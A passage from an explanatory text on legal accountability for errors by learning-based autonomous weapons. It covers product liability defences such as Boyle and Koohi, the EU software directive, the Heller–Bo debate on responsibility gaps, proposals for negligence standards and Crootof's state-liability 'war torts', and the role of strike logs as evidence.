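Under product liability law, people injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker, often without proving carelessness. The driver's family might argue that a drone that attacks harvesters is defective. Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that neither civil nor criminal law guarantees adequate accountability for people involved in using fully autonomous weapons.

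In the United States, makers of military equipment have strong defences against liability. The Supreme Court set out one of them in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter whose co-pilot drowned after a crash. A manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers known to the manufacturer but not to the government.

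It is unclear how this defence applies to learned software. The army might specify a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, but nobody can specify in pixel values what the recogniser should treat as a gun. If the manufacturer chose the training images and the army never examined them, the family could argue that the army had not approved the part of the design that failed. The manufacturer could reply that the required rate was precise enough and that the drone met it.

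*Koohi v. United States* (1992) is closer to the harvester case. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, relatives of people killed on board sued the American government and the makers of the ship's air defence system. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of both sets of claims, ruling that an exception in American law for combat activities protected the companies as well as the government. An American court that followed this decision would probably dismiss the family's claim before considering whether the recogniser was defective.

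A 2024 EU directive on defective products, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after it goes on sale. That could make it easier to sue the maker of a product that learned something dangerous in use. No court has tested whether the directive would help someone injured by a weapon in a foreign war.

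### Is the gap any wider than with soldiers?

Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes make errors for which no one is criminally responsible, but he doesn't think this is a reason to ban them, because human soldiers make such errors too. Nobody is guilty of a war crime when a reliable missile malfunctions, when wind carries bombs aimed at a military base into a nearby town, or when a drone operator kills mourners at a funeral, honestly believing they are Taliban fighters. Heller therefore thinks critics must show that autonomous weapons would make such errors more often than soldiers do.

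He also argues that unpredictability is a poor excuse after the first error, because an operator who kept using a weapon after it had unexpectedly caused a violation of the law could hardly plead ignorance. This is a good point about repeated errors, and it gives armies a reason to tell every unit about each wrongful strike, since the next commander may otherwise not know about it.

Bo replies that the existing gap in responsibility should not be the standard. It exists partly because the law mainly punishes intended harm and because governments have little will to investigate the rest. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how analysts and commanders can each persuade themselves that somebody else caused a civilian's death. With autonomous weapons, they could also blame the software.

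This reply makes a convincing case for reforming the law, but it does not show that autonomous weapons widen the gap. Heller could agree that the law should punish more careless killings by both soldiers and drone commanders.

But Heller's own test can give an odd result. Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers make ten wrongful strikes in a season. Three are reckless, and a court could convict nobody for the other seven. Drones then replace the soldiers and make eight wrongful strikes, all of them honest errors. By Heller's test, the accountability objection succeeds because the strikes for which nobody could be convicted have risen from seven to eight, even though total wrongful strikes have fallen from ten to eight.

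Which figure matters more depends on the purpose of punishment. Heller treats accountability mainly as a way to prevent future crimes, so on his view the drop from ten to eight should count for more. Human Rights Watch adds that punishment gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty person condemned, but if every drone strike was an honest error, no one was guilty. The objection is stronger if the errors come from careless testing or planning that the law does not treat as a crime.

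### Proposals to close the gap

Heller quotes a passage in which the legal scholar Neha Jain states much of the argument against learning-based weapons. Jain says there will inevitably be error that "cannot be fully predicted or controlled by the programmer". The word "fully" makes this claim weaker and more plausible than saying that nobody controls the errors at all.

Jain looks to recklessness and negligence as grounds for holding individuals responsible. A negligence standard would allow courts to convict the commander who never asked about the harvest. It would also remove the advantage of not reading a test report. However, it might make commanders prefer weapons whose errors are harder to prove, such as artillery, which has no false-alarm rate on file for a prosecutor to cite.

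In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) argues that criminal law is the wrong way to handle accidental strikes by autonomous weapons. Criminal law suits acts that society wants to forbid altogether, such as massacres, but autonomous weapons may be too useful to forbid. Tort law, which compensates people for civil wrongs, is designed for activities that are valuable but dangerous. Crootof compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which injured many people by accident and led courts to develop modern tort law.

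In 2016 Crootof proposed making states liable for "war torts", defined as serious violations of humanitarian law that give rise to state responsibility. Crootof argues for strict liability, meaning that victims would not have to prove fault. In 2022 Crootof extended the discussion to lawful but unintended harm from any weapon. A scheme covering such harm could compensate the driver's family even if testers had sampled farmland in August and everyone had done their job.

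Strict liability would also give armies a reason to avoid errors. Suppose a state must pay a hypothetical $500,000 for each wrongful strike. In the earlier example of operating limits, searching the whole square for an hour led to an average of 9.9 wrongful strikes, so the state would pay $4.95 million on average. The mission with every limit averaged 0.01 wrongful strikes, which would reduce the average payment to $5,000. A rich state might still choose to pay the larger amount, so limits on use would be needed as well as compensation.

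States would have to agree to this, and their record is discouraging. Crootof cites research on more than a dozen treaties that would make polluters compensate victims in other countries. Few of these treaties have entered into force. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* proposes another mechanism, which would impute accountability for a killing when investigators cannot reliably trace it to an individual and political accountability fails. It would also need states willing to accept responsibility for deaths they can now call accidents.

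### Finding out what happened

A claim against anyone requires evidence. Bo and colleagues write that the opacity of learned software makes an error hard for investigators to explain, but that a weapon can also keep detailed digital logs, which the American and British governments have argued could make investigations easier.

A useful log of the harvester strike would contain the image, the score of 0.94, and the drone's position and software version. If the recogniser was frozen, investigators could run the same version on the same image and reproduce the error. If it had been learning during the mission, they would also need its parameters at the moment of the strike.

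The criminal case against the commander would depend more on ordinary documents, such as the test report, the mission order and any warnings about the harvest, than on why the recogniser gave that score, which the court may not need to know. How the software works matters more when the family has to prove that the drone was defective, or when prosecutors have to connect a programmer's decision to the death.

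Most of this evidence would belong to the army that launched the drone. States usually investigate their own forces, and no international rule specifies how they must collect or assess evidence. Bo and colleagues report criticism that such investigations favour military sources over civilian ones and treat each incident separately, which makes repeated errors hard to notice. Treating incidents separately is a serious weakness when a fleet runs identical software, because a second strike on a harvester may be the best evidence that the first was not an isolated accident.

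### No prosecutions by 2025

According to Bo, as of 2025 nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system, so one could only predict how courts would treat a known error rate or a programmer's omission. The Geneva conference of November 2026 produced no binding rules, so it did not settle these questions either.

Two strikes in 2026 could lead to the first cases. The missiles that hit the school in Minab were not autonomous, but a trial could test whether relying on a Maven recommendation without checking it is reckless or merely negligent. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia is closer to the harvester case because it reportedly used AI to find its target and investigators recovered its computer.

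Ukraine joined the International Criminal Court in January 2025, and the court has jurisdiction over war crimes committed on Ukrainian territory. If it took up the Zaporizhzhia strike, it would apply the Rome Statute. Proof that Russian commanders took an unjustifiable risk with experimental software might not be enough to convict them under the statute, even if prosecutors also showed exactly how the recogniser went wrong.
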